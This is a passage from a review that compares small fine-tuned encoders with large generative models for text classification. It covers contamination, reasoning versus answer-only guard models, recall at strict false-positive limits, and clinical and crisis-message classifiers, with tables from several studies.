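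Such a comparison is useful to a clinic that is deciding whether to pay for labels, but a clinic that already has labels needs a study that fine-tuned generative models too. In *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025) fine-tuned five open generative models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and four smaller models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on the same labels from 22 datasets. A large model had the highest macro F1 on 21 datasets, but the average gain over the small models was only 1.9%, and the large models took 8.5 times as long to train and run. Cunha and colleagues recommend the large models where accuracy matters most and the user can afford them, and RoBERTa as a compromise.

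On SST-2, Llama 3.1 scored an F1 of 96.5 and RoBERTa 93.2, a small gap that still means roughly half as many errors for Llama. On AG News the scores were 95.7 and 94.2. The best prompted scores in Valdes Gonzalez's study were 94.4 on SST-2 and 91.4 on AG News, both from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies split the data differently, but an open model with 8 billion parameters and plenty of labeled data appears to beat a leading commercial model without it. Sometimes a much simpler method is enough. On a collection of newsgroup posts, a support vector machine, a statistical method that predates neural language models, scored 89.8, compared with 86.8 for RoBERTa and 90.4 for Llama 3.1. It took under three minutes, while Llama took more than two hours.

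The benefit of size may be greater when labels are scarce. Šuppa and Kopčan gave several methods the same 500 training labels, plus a validation set, and measured how much of the gap between an untrained Jev and the published model each method closed. The median was 59% for an encoder, 72% for Jev with optimised questions, and 97% for Qwen3.8-27B, an open generative model fine-tuned for about an hour on one GPU. They had picked most of the 13 test cases because the gap was large, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere. Vajjala and Shimangaud used up to 12,000 labels per language and found that a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was about as accurate as BERT on most tasks, and five points more accurate on the task with 60 categories.

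A few labeled examples can change which model performs better. Vajjala and Shimangaud found that a small encoder fine-tuned on just ten examples per category beat GPT-4 by more than 5% at classifying Bible verses and the domains of voice commands, but did worse than GPT-4 on sentiment.

### Test sets in the pretraining data

A generative model's pretraining data may also include the benchmark's answers, because the data come largely from the web, which has copies of popular test sets with their labels. A model that has memorised them will do well on the benchmark but no better on a clinic's messages, a problem researchers call contamination. Valdes Gonzalez's prompts for all four datasets name the dataset, which might help a model reproduce what it has memorised. BERT is less exposed. Its pretraining data may include DBPedia's descriptions, because they come from Wikipedia, but would not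 include the labels.

Few researchers can check whether a commercial model was trained on a benchmark's test data, because developers rarely publish their training data. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) therefore warns that its "zero-shot" systems are zero-shot only with respect to its own data and task. Šuppa and Kopčan didn't test for contamination either, but they point out that Clef, a typed decision model from Cloudflare, did much better than Jev on several test sets built from two public datasets on which Clef's developers also report results.

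Contamination mostly favours the prompted model, so it makes an encoder's win more convincing and a prompted model's win less so. Vajjala and Shimangaud doubt that it affected their results much, because the prompted models lost on every task except sentiment, but this reasoning does not rule out contamination on sentiment itself. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues kept most of their test sets off the public web to prevent contamination, but not the sentiment data, on which the prompted models did so well. Neither study can show how much of the prompted models' success on sentiment came from memorized test data.

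Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested whether 14 models had memorised medical exam questions by showing them only the answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, which suggests that they had seen many of the questions before. But their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memory probably accounts for little of their score. The test is imperfect because a model can sometimes infer an unseen question from distinctive answers, and can fail to reconstruct one it has seen.

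### Models from late 2026

The safest way to avoid contamination is to test on new labels. For *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) had two people label sentences from the tweets of Nepali politicians and journalists, and kept 3,189 on which both agreed. In October 2026 they tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, against encoders they had fine-tuned on 2,235 of the sentences. In classifying sentences as positive, neutral or negative, Claude had a macro F1 of 0.896, Gemini 0.891 and the best encoder 0.877. With 479 test sentences, these differences aren't statistically significant. So a prompted model can match a trained encoder on sentiment without having seen the labels, at least on sentences clear enough for two people to agree.

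With labels on a five-point scale, Claude outperformed the best encoder, scoring 0.838 against 0.734. The encoders had too few extreme cases to learn from, as only 14 training sentences were rated strongly negative by both annotators. This matters for sensitive uses, where the most important label is often the rarest.

The same study shows how easily a careless setup can decide a comparison. By default, the software that splits text into tokens for NepBERTa, the best of the encoders, deletes many of the vowel signs in Nepali script, and NepBERTa scored only 0.793 on the three-way task with that setting. Baral and colleagues corrected it, which raised the score by more than eight points. Without the correction, NepBERTa would have looked far worse than Claude. Comparisons can also rely on outdated encoders. Valdes Gonzalez's three encoders are from 2018 and 2019, and none of the studies described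 here tested ModernBERT.

Outdated generative models are a bigger problem. Vajjala and Shimangaud used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, and as late as October 2026, *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) reported that RoBERTa beat GPT-3.5 by 96% to 83% at sorting survey answers into 16 classes. Such scores are weak evidence about current models. *VRLLM* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, used without training, did substantially better than earlier leading models at classifying 10,000 of a company's transactions. The data are private, so contamination is unlikely, but they are tables rather than ordinary text. The researchers still concluded that they needed task-specific training to get fine-grained scores. A later section covers Airbnb's comparison from late 2026, which used real traffic.

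Newer models still have trouble with unstated rules. Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev's questions to GPT-6 Luna Decisions, OpenAI's typed decision model. Its outcome matched Jev's on 41 of 45 test sets, and it fell short of the trained model on every test set they ran where they had blamed a poor result on an unstated rule. A leading generative model that reasons before it answers might do better on these test sets, though.

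## Experiments that change one factor at a time

A fine-tuned encoder and a prompted GPT-4o differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference caused the result. The cause matters because a clinic can change each factor separately, for example by fine-tuning a generative model or using one without written reasoning. To separate the causes, researchers compare models that are as alike as possible except in one respect. They have done this for architecture and for written reasoning, although with models that are small by the standards of late 2026.

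### Architecture

The cleanest test of architecture is the Ettin suite, Weller and colleagues' pairs of encoders and generative models. Both models in a pair trained on the same 2 trillion tokens (a third of that for the largest pair), the encoder by filling in hidden words and the generative model by predicting the next word. Weller and colleagues then fine-tuned both on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

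They also trained each finished model further on the other's pretraining task, using 50 billion tokens for most model sizes. The table gives accuracy on MNLI.

| Parameters | Encoder | Generative model | Generative model retrained as encoder | Encoder retrained as generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
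| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The encoder scored 1.9 to 3.6 points higher at every size, and at 150 and 400 million parameters it made about a quarter fewer errors. Each encoder with at least 68 million parameters also scored higher than the next larger generative model, which was more than twice its size. A much bigger difference in size can outweigh this advantage. In Cunha and colleagues' benchmark, the fine-tuned generative models were many times larger than the encoders and slightly more accurate.

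Generative models retrained as encoders improved by at most half a point, and the two largest got worse. Encoders retrained to generate text lost some accuracy, but at every size they still beat the models trained to generate text from the start. The task a model is first pretrained on therefore seems to matter more than whether it ends up reading text in one direction or both. However, the retraining was only about 2.5% as long as the original training, and a longer run might have closed the gap.

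A study with a smaller training budget of 100 billion tokens had a contrary result. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that models became better encoders if they first learned to predict the next word and then to fill in hidden words than if they only learned to fill in hidden words. Weller and colleagues think the smaller budget explains the difference, because models learn from every token when predicting the next word, while their encoders learned only from the 15 to 30% that were hidden. That explanation is plausible but untested, and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) points out that none of the earlier studies analysed why switching tasks helps.

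A clinic would download a finished model, so the dispute matters less to it than which models are available. Weller and colleagues expect an encoder with 3 billion parameters to beat the generative models with 7 billion or more that lead some rankings, but they had no such encoder to test. Their evidence on classification also comes from a single task.

### Guard models with and without reasoning

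Most guard models are generative models with billions of parameters, fine-tuned to write a verdict, and some newer ones write a chain of thought first. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built models of this newer kind from 127,000 examples in four public datasets. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct answer and asked it to write the reasoning that leads from one to the other. They then fine-tuned Llama models to write that reasoning and judge whether the user's request is harmful, whether the AI's reply is harmful, and whether the AI refused. In a second stage, they picked examples on which a model's answers varied between attempts and trained it to prefer the outputs that ended in the right answer.

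Liu and colleagues also trained models to give only the answers. The table shows F1 averaged over the three questions, before the second stage.

| Model | Answers only, one dataset | Answers only, four datasets | Reasoning and answers, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 74.3 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3B | 73.6 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Llama 8B | 78.9 | 67.5 | 83.3 |

Reasoning seems to add 6 points to the smallest model and 16 to the largest. But the answers-only models trained on four datasets did suspiciously badly. Larger ones did worse, and the largest scored 11 points lower with four datasets than with one. Its F1 on the refusal question fell from 88 to 57. This may be because some of the datasets don't record whether the AI refused, so the models learned from incomplete answers.

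Na ran a better-controlled version of the test in June 2026. Every example in GuardReasoner's finished training set has an answer to all three questions, so Na trained models on the set with and without the reasoning, keeping the base model, the rest of the data and the training schedule the same. Na also trained a ModernBERT encoder called LeanGuard on the answers. The table shows average F1 on 13 public test sets, over three runs.

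| Base model | Parameters | With chain of thought | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

On the Llama model, the chain made no measurable difference. The gap of 0.07 is smaller than the variation between runs (standard deviation up to 0.4). Na's answers-only Llama also scored 6.7 points higher than Liu and colleagues' version, which supports the suspicion that Liu and colleagues' baseline was faulty. A difference in scoring can't explain that gap, since the released GuardReasoner-1B scores 82.05 under Na's method and 81.75 under Liu and colleagues'.

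T5 scored seven points lower with the chain. Na suggests this was because T5 learned from well-written chains but had to continue from its own in use, so early mistakes led to later ones.

One pass through the data may be too little for a model to learn to reason well. However, the released GuardReasoner-1B, which was trained for three passes plus the second stage, scored only 0.63 points higher than the answers-only Llama trained for one pass. Na extends the finding to 3 billion parameters, but the evidence there is weaker because Na had no answers-only model of that size and compared GuardReasoner-3B, which scored 82.50, with the encoder.

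LeanGuard's lead over both Llama versions is not a controlled result either. ModernBERT's pretraining differed from Llama's, and Na trained all of ModernBERT's weights but only a small set of weights added to Llama. Na therefore claims only that a small encoder is good enough for this task.

Some evidence suggests that extra computation before the answer does help. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a Llama 8B guard, CoLaGuard, on GuardReasoner's data, but gradually replaced the written reasoning with six steps in which the model's internal vector feeds back in as its next input. CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner's F1 (83.78 against 83.77 on ten tests) without writing any reasoning. With the six steps removed, its F1 fell to 80.92. However, CoLaGuard had trained to use those steps, so removing them may have lowered its score more than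 training without them would have. Sai and colleagues didn't train an answers-only model on the same data, and the model without reasoning that they used for comparison, Llama Guard 3, scored 75.55 but had different training data.

They also found that GuardReasoner 8B took 4.4 seconds per query, while CoLaGuard took 0.34. Using a GPU and software that speeds up generation, Liu and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds per query for GuardReasoner 8B and 14 for their answers-only model. The two studies probably differ because Liu and colleagues processed many queries together, which brings the time added by reasoning well below Na's bound.

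*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which proposes a new kind of reasoning guard, also acknowledges that existing reasoning guards do not consistently outperform guards without reasoning.

### Whether the chain changes the verdict

A chain of thought can't add information about the message, because the model writes it from the message alone. It could still help by breaking a hard decision into easier steps. Na argues that this doesn't happen in GuardReasoner because the verdict is already fixed when the chain begins.

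Na offers two measurements as evidence. When the guard generated several new chains for the same input, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a probe, which is a linear classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. The probe was trained on vectors from the end of the chain and then applied to earlier ones. Its confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the chain and at the end.

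Neither result proves the point. Resampling compares one chain with another, so it could miss a guard that writes similar chains every time but still depends on them. The probe's average confidence could also stay flat while its confidence rises in some cases and falls in others.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found signs that reasoning does influence the verdict. They stopped models partway through their reasoning and measured the probability of "unsafe" at each token. For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99%. The average also rose across all the harmless messages that the models wrongly flagged, including for a Llama model fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data. Part of that rise is inevitable because the researchers selected messages that ended with a high probability.

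The comparison of whole verdicts avoids this problem. Without reasoning, Llama-3-8B, which was not trained as a guard, flagged 1,095 harmless texts. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and flagged 63 others. GuardReasoner may behave differently because it was trained on reasoning chains that GPT-4o wrote to justify answers it already had. A later section covers whether written reasoning faithfully explains a model's answer.

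### Training on wrong labels

To test how well LeanGuard tolerates annotators' mistakes, Na corrupted a random share of its training labels. Its F1 fell from 83.04 with the original labels to 82.16 with 10% corrupted, 81.54 with 20% and 80.56 with 30%. The answers-only T5's F1 fell almost twice as much, from 80.02 to 75.43.

Na uses this result to argue that a heavier reasoning guard isn't more robust, but never trained a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels. The errors were also random, and random errors are fairly harmless because they don't all push the model the same way. If a clinic's annotators consistently overlooked crises that patients describe indirectly, an encoder would learn to miss them too.

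Na's results on the amount of data are more directly useful. The encoder already reached 81.43 with a quarter of the training set, about 32,000 examples. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), guard models improved quickly up to 2,500 training examples and gained little beyond 5,000. A clinic that changes its rules may therefore need to relabel only a few thousand messages, if enough of them are real crises.

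### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

F1 measures a guard's performance at a single threshold, often one that flags too many harmless messages for real use. A stricter test is to cap the false-positive rate, raise the threshold until the guard meets the cap, and measure the remaining recall. This recall depends only on how the guard ranks messages, so recalibrating its scores without changing their order has no effect.

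With false positives limited to 1%, Na found a recall of 44.8% for LeanGuard and 10.1% for the reasoning guard. The reasoning guard's score was the probability of the word "harmful" after its chain of reasoning. Both recall figures are too low for a safety filter working alone. If the same rates held for the clinic with 500 crises among 100,000 messages, LeanGuard would find 224 crises and the reasoning guard about 50, each with 995 false alarms.

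This comparison changes the architecture and size as well as the reasoning. In a study from Apple, Chegini and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by running the same models with it on and off. The models had two tasks: judging whether prompts and replies are safe, and detecting hallucinations by checking whether an answer is supported by the document it is supposed to rely on. The researchers tested general Llama and Qwen models, three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, a Llama-3-8B that they fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data, and Lynx, a Llama model fine-tuned to detect hallucinations. To switch the reasoning off, they made the model start its answer immediately, and they read the probabilities it assigned to the two labels.

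The table gives a selection of the results in per cent, averaged over the test sets for each task.

| Model | Task | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | Recall at 1% limit, on | Recall at 1% limit, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Safety | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Safety | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
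| K2-Think | Safety | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | Safety | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hallucination | 83.8 | 81.7 | 32.6 | 51.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 85.8 | 81.4 | 39.2 | 51.8 |
| K2-Think | Hallucination | 85.7 | 83.1 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| Lynx-8B | Hallucination | 83.0 | 71.9 | 35.4 | 46.5 |

Chegini and colleagues report 19 such pairs of averages. Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of them but lowered recall at the 1% limit in all 19. The disadvantage is smaller at looser limits. At 5%, the fine-tuned Llama had a recall of 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without, while Lynx-8B had slightly higher recall with reasoning.

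The cause is overconfidence. After writing out reasoning that argues for "unsafe", a model gives that label a probability close to one, whether or not the reasoning is right. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless messages and a 1% limit on false alarms, which allows ten. If the model wrongly scores 50 of them above 0.99, the threshold has to rise above most of those scores, so the model also misses every unsafe message that scores below it. Without reasoning, the model's mistakes tend to get middling scores, so a threshold can separate them from the clear cases.

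On safety tasks, the gain in accuracy from reasoning is also worth less than it seems, because it depends on the default threshold of 0.5. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the fine-tuned Llama was 67% accurate without reasoning and 81% accurate with it. But the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scored above a randomly chosen harmless one was 95% without reasoning and 92% with it. The model therefore ranked texts better without reasoning, and its accuracy was lower only because the threshold was in the wrong place. Averaged over the safety test sets, the same ranking measure was higher without reasoning for seven of the nine models. A clinic that sets its own threshold would probably lose little on such a task by switching the reasoning off.

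The fine-tuned Llama was trained on examples that included reasoning. This may be why its accuracy fell by 3.7 points when it answered without reasoning, while Na's model, which was trained to give only answers, lost no accuracy.

Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, but turning reasoning off generally still worked better. For hallucination detection, averaging the scores from both modes combined the accuracy of reasoning with good recall at the 1% limit. However, this requires running the model twice, and one of those runs still has to generate the reasoning chain.

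Recall at such a strict limit is also hard to measure. XSTest, one of the safety test sets, has only 446 replies, so a 1% limit allows at most four false alarms, and a few odd messages can decide the result.

### Where reasoning should help

Na's reasoning guards had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and none of these experiments included a leading model from late 2026. The texts were mostly short and in English. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner-1B even with its input limited to the first 512 tokens, so the tests can't show how either model would handle a long medical record.

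The labels in these benchmarks are also unreliable. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators, who could see GuardReasoner's explanations, to recheck cases it had apparently got wrong. After the corrections, GuardReasoner 8B's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9. GPT-4o's rose by only 3.3 points and Llama Guard 3's by 0.9, which suggests that the procedure favoured GuardReasoner. Even so, with labels this uncertain, a one-point difference between guards is weak evidence that one is better.

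Na accepts that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. A single weighted sum of the encoder's internal values ranked a harmful text above a harmless one 92.6% of the time, which leaves little for reasoning to improve. Na expects reasoning to help where a decision has several stages, such as rules that combine conditions or require looking something up, and possibly with other languages and images. For example, a clinic might flag patients who report taking more than their prescribed dose, which would require the system to find the prescription and compare two numbers. Na also notes that a written rationale can be useful to an auditor even if it never changes the verdict, and suggests generating one only on request.

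Chegini and colleagues' hallucination tests support this account. QwQ-32B gained most from reasoning on DROP, where checking an answer often means counting or doing arithmetic with facts from a passage, and on FinanceBench, which uses companies' financial reports. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 80% on DROP and from 60% to 90% on FinanceBench. With false positives limited to 5%, its recall on FinanceBench rose from 19% to 53%. But on DROP, with false positives limited to 1%, it caught only about 6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 7% without.

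## Studies of medical text and mental health messages

Medical text is harder to label than film reviews or news articles. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations, fragments and copied passages, and interpreting them takes expertise, so clinicians or trained coders usually supply the labels. Most notes are also private, which makes it less likely that a generative model's pretraining data included the answers.

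### Hospital notes and pathology reports

Small models did much better than large ones in the early comparisons. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, Lehman and colleagues (2023) tested 12 models on three tasks that use hospital notes. One task came from CLIP, a collection of discharge summaries in which experts marked every sentence that calls for action after the patient goes home. The models had to find these sentences and sort them into seven categories, such as appointments, medication and lab tests. The best encoder had 345 million parameters and was pretrained on medical papers and hospital notes. After fine-tuning, it had a macro F1 of 0.707, while GPT-3, which is 500 times larger, had 0.146 when prompted with examples. Models fine-tuned on only five discharge summaries also did better than GPT-3.

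Part of the reason is a labelling rule that a prompted model could hardly infer. CLIP splits the summaries into very short pieces, so a heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" counts as a sentence and takes the label of the sentence after it. Medical knowledge didn't help much with reading hospital notes. PubMedGPT, a generative model pretrained on medical papers, scored ten points higher than the encoder GatorTron on the US medical licensing exam, but after fine-tuning, GatorTron read the notes better on nearly every measure.

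Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, repeated the CLIP task with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used one prompt to ask whether a sentence called for action and another to ask for its category, and gave the model 10 to 30 consecutive sentences at a time. The generative models reached a macro F1 of 0.570 on the categories, compared with 0.668 for a fine-tuned BERT model from earlier work. The gap between prompted models and Lehman and colleagues' best encoder shrank by about three-quarters in three years, though the two studies used different prompts and GPT-3 was tested on only a quarter of the test set.

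Dalmia and colleagues also conclude that generative models match or beat BERT at the easier step of spotting sentences that call for action, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.895. But they compare this with the same BERT score of 0.668, which measures how well BERT assigns categories, so the comparison can't show which model is better at the easier step.

The British Columbia Cancer Registry has far more labels than most hospitals. Gondara, Sayle and colleagues (2025), in *Small or Large?*, used its pathology reports for three tasks of increasing difficulty: deciding whether a report describes a tumour that the registry must record, assigning the tumour to one of 19 groups, and identifying which of six types of leukaemia a report describes. They fine-tuned three encoders and compared them with Mistral Nemo, an open generative model that they gave instructions but did not fine-tune. They also continued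 pretraining two of the encoders on a million of the registry's unlabelled reports before fine-tuning them. The table gives macro F1.

| Model | Parameters | Must record or not (40,000 labels) | Tumour group (16,000 labels) | Leukaemia type (1,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, prompted | 12 billion | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| PathologyBERT | 108 million | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
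| GatorTron | 345 million | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa, with registry pretraining | 125 million | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| GatorTron, with registry pretraining | 345 million | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The fine-tuned small models outperformed the prompted one on the first two tasks, but on leukaemia types RoBERTa and PathologyBERT scored slightly below Mistral Nemo, although the abstract states that the small models consistently did better. With only 447 test reports, a gap of four or five points could be due to chance. The more useful finding is that unlabelled reports can partly make up for a shortage of labels. Pretraining on the registry's own reports raised GatorTron's leukaemia score from 0.78 to 0.89 with the same 1,000 labels, but made no difference where labels were plentiful.

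Mistral Nemo was a modest baseline even in 2025, and Gondara and colleagues didn't fine-tune it, because they wanted to reflect the limited resources of a typical registry. The study therefore shows what a registry with thousands of labels gains by training a small classifier instead of prompting a mid-sized model, but not how a leading model would perform.

A prompted model can also do worse than a fine-tuned classifier when its prompt includes the annotators' guidelines. For *StudyTypeTeller* (Doneva, de Viragh and colleagues, 2025), two people sorted 2,645 abstracts of neuroscience papers into 14 types, such as drug trials in humans, animal studies and case reports. The researchers fine-tuned seven encoders on about 1,600 of the abstracts (the paper prints 1,851, probably with two digits swapped, since the parts would otherwise total more than 2,645). The best encoder, SciBERT, had an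 F1 of 0.84. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 reached 0.645 with its best prompt, which had the model decide whether the paper was an animal study and then choose the exact type. Several other prompts included the annotation guidelines, but none of them scored higher.

Both kinds of model scored up to 0.99 on the simple question of whether a paper was an animal study. GPT-4 beat SciBERT on three of the 14 types, all of them studies of treatments, but did badly on types with less obvious boundaries, such as "remaining", the category for everything that fitted nowhere else. The guidelines didn't eliminate the performance gap, which is consistent with Šuppa and Kopčan's finding that labelled examples contain information that is hard to put into words. A current model might follow the same guidelines much better.

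Literature reviews don't settle whether small classifiers or large generative models perform better. Sakai and Lam (2026), in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, review 65 studies and conclude that large language models consistently outperformed traditional machine learning. However, they count BERT and its variants as large language models, so their conclusion mostly compares both kinds of model with older statistical methods. They also include no studies from after the third quarter of 2024.

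### Fine-tuning both on the same medical labels

Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, compared the two kinds of model on messages patients had sent to a health system in Illinois. Physicians helped label 280 messages by urgency, by whether they raised one issue or several, and by topic. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and two medical encoders on nine-tenths of the messages, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A full label is correct only if the urgency, the number of issues and the topics are all correct.

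| Model | Urgency | One issue or several | Full label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 76.2 | 67.9 | – |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 71 | 75 | 39 |
| ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 79 | 79 | 43 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 90 | 54 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 97.5 | 95.95 | 97.8 |

At face value, these results strongly favor the generative model, and GPT-4o plausibly needs fewer examples than an encoder, but some of the figures look odd. Fine-tuned GPT-4o did better on the full label than on the question of whether a message raises one issue or several, even though the full label includes that question. This is surprising but possible, because the researchers trained a separate model for each task. Each test used 28 messages, so one message changes the ten-test average by 0.36 points, and no whole number of correct answers gives 95.95 or 97.8 unless the tests differed in size.

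The encoders probably also had too little training. They made three passes through about 250 messages in batches of five, so their weights were updated only about 150 times. BioBERT judged urgency worse than logistic regression did, which suggests that the training didn't work properly. Shifa and colleagues report only accuracy, not recall on urgent messages.

*MERLIN-DDx* (November 2026), a more recent study with more data, supports the same conclusion. It compares models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital admissions, where most codes are rare. An encoder based on ModernBERT and fine-tuned on 10,400 admissions had a macro F1 of 8.2 out of 100. Without fine-tuning, MedGemma-27B, Google's medical generative model, scored 7.6 and Qwen3-8B scored 5.0. Generative models fine-tuned for the task beat the encoder at every size.

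Those fine-tuned models learned to write out diagnostic reasoning, while other versions in the paper were trained on the labels alone. On the most detailed codes, the labels-only versions did better at 8 billion parameters and above, much as Na found with guard models. No model reached a macro F1 of 6 on those codes, so none could replace a human coder. Fine-tuning can also go wrong without any error message. One of three training runs of the encoder PubMedBERT produced a model that assigned almost every code to almost every patient, with 96.6% recall and 2.7% precision.

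### Moving a classifier to another hospital

All the scores so far come from test records that resemble the training records, usually because both are from the same institution. A hospital that buys a classifier needs to know how well it works on records from institutions that weren't in the training data.

In *Integrating Wound Images and Clinical Text for Pressure Injury Assessment*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify pressure injuries, or bedsores, into six categories based on depth and appearance. They collected about 2,000 public photographs, each with a written description, and the models used the photographs, the descriptions or both. BERT, using only the descriptions, was 99.5% accurate on test cases from the same collection. On 391 cases from a hospital in Yunnan, China, BERT and three older kinds of text classifier were only 16 to 20% accurate, compared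 with about 17% for picking a category at random.

Some decline is unsurprising. The public collection contained mostly stage 2, stage 4 and "unstageable" wounds, while the hospital's patients had mostly stage 1 and 2, so a classifier that had learned how common each category was would have predicted the wrong ones too often. Different clinicians also wrote the hospital's descriptions, in a different style. The score of 99.5% was probably inflated to begin with, because the text models relied on phrases such as "full-thickness skin loss". Clinicians use such phrases to define the stages, so a description often came close to stating the answer.

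But a change of hospital can hardly explain a fall to chance. Models that used only the photographs were also just 18 to 30% accurate on the hospital's cases, yet a model that combined photographs with descriptions processed by BERT was 98.4% accurate on the same cases. Two inputs that are nearly useless separately rarely produce nearly perfect accuracy together, so a mistake in the testing is a more likely explanation. For example, the researchers may have matched descriptions to the wrong cases when they tested the text models, or included the hospital's cases in the combined models' training data.

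The generative models seem to have done better. Among the models that read only text, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B did best on the hospital's cases, though the encoders had done very poorly. Wang and colleagues recommend an image model joined to a small generative model with 1.5 billion parameters. They report its accuracy as 82.9% in one place and 92.3% in another, both below the 98.4% of the combination with BERT. They also chose the model by its results on the hospital's cases, so those cases are not an independent test of it. These results are not good evidence that generative models transfer better between hospitals.

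Smaller declines are more believable. *TabiBERT* (2025) describes Yamagishi and colleagues' study of Japanese radiology reports, in which ModernBERT was about as accurate as BERT on reports like those it had trained on but did worse than BERT on reports from outside. A hospital that can't retrain its model may therefore be better off with the older encoder, even if a newer one does just as well on familiar reports.

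Before relying on a classifier from elsewhere, a hospital can test it on a labelled sample of its own records. A hundred records would be enough to show a fall in accuracy from 99% to 20%, but they would not reliably show a fall from 95% to 90%, because an accuracy of 90% measured on 100 records has a margin of error of about six points either way. The hospital should also adjust the threshold to its own mix of cases. If accuracy is still too low, it can fine-tune the encoder further on local records, subject to the medical software rules covered in a later section. A prompted model needs the same local test, because a prompt that works on one set of messages can fail on another.

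### Detecting crises in messages

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a mental health crisis filter from Verily, a health technology company owned by Alphabet. The filter, which scored highly, is a large generative model with a GPT architecture and a detailed prompt. It reads one message at a time. One step detects whether the message signals a crisis, and another classifies the type, such as suicide, self-harm, abuse or psychosis.

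The researchers used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them crisis messages, and two clinicians labelled them all. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages (a sensitivity, or recall, of 0.990) and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 900 (a specificity of 0.992). The researchers then tested it on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a safety dataset that NVIDIA published, after the clinicians had corrected 7% of the labels. The table compares the filter with two general moderation models.

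| Model | Sensitivity, Verily's messages | Specificity, Verily's messages | Sensitivity, NVIDIA's messages | Specificity, NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA's guard model | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

On the outside data, the filter still caught nearly every crisis, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. In the earlier example of a clinic with 100,000 messages a day, that would mean about 14,000 false alarms instead of 800. Verily's filter still had the highest sensitivity of the three models, but they no longer differed significantly in specificity. NVIDIA had trained its model on messages from that dataset, so that model's scores there may be too high.

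Verily's messages were easy to classify. In 91% of the crisis messages, the writer stated the risk outright, as in "I want to kill myself". The harmless ones were about things like appointments, insurance and prescriptions, and few resembled messages from someone unhappy but safe. The company also appears to have developed the filter using the same 1,800 messages it tested it on, and most of the researchers work for Verily and own shares in it. They acknowledge that none of the messages came from real users, and recommend the filter only as a screening tool with a human checking its alerts.

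Real messages contain many borderline cases. In early trials for *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, GPT-4o mini had trouble separating suicidal language from signs of depression or anxiety when the prompt contained no examples. The researchers therefore gave it a shortened version of the human coders' manual and eight labelled examples. A clinic that prompts a model may also need to provide coding instructions and examples.

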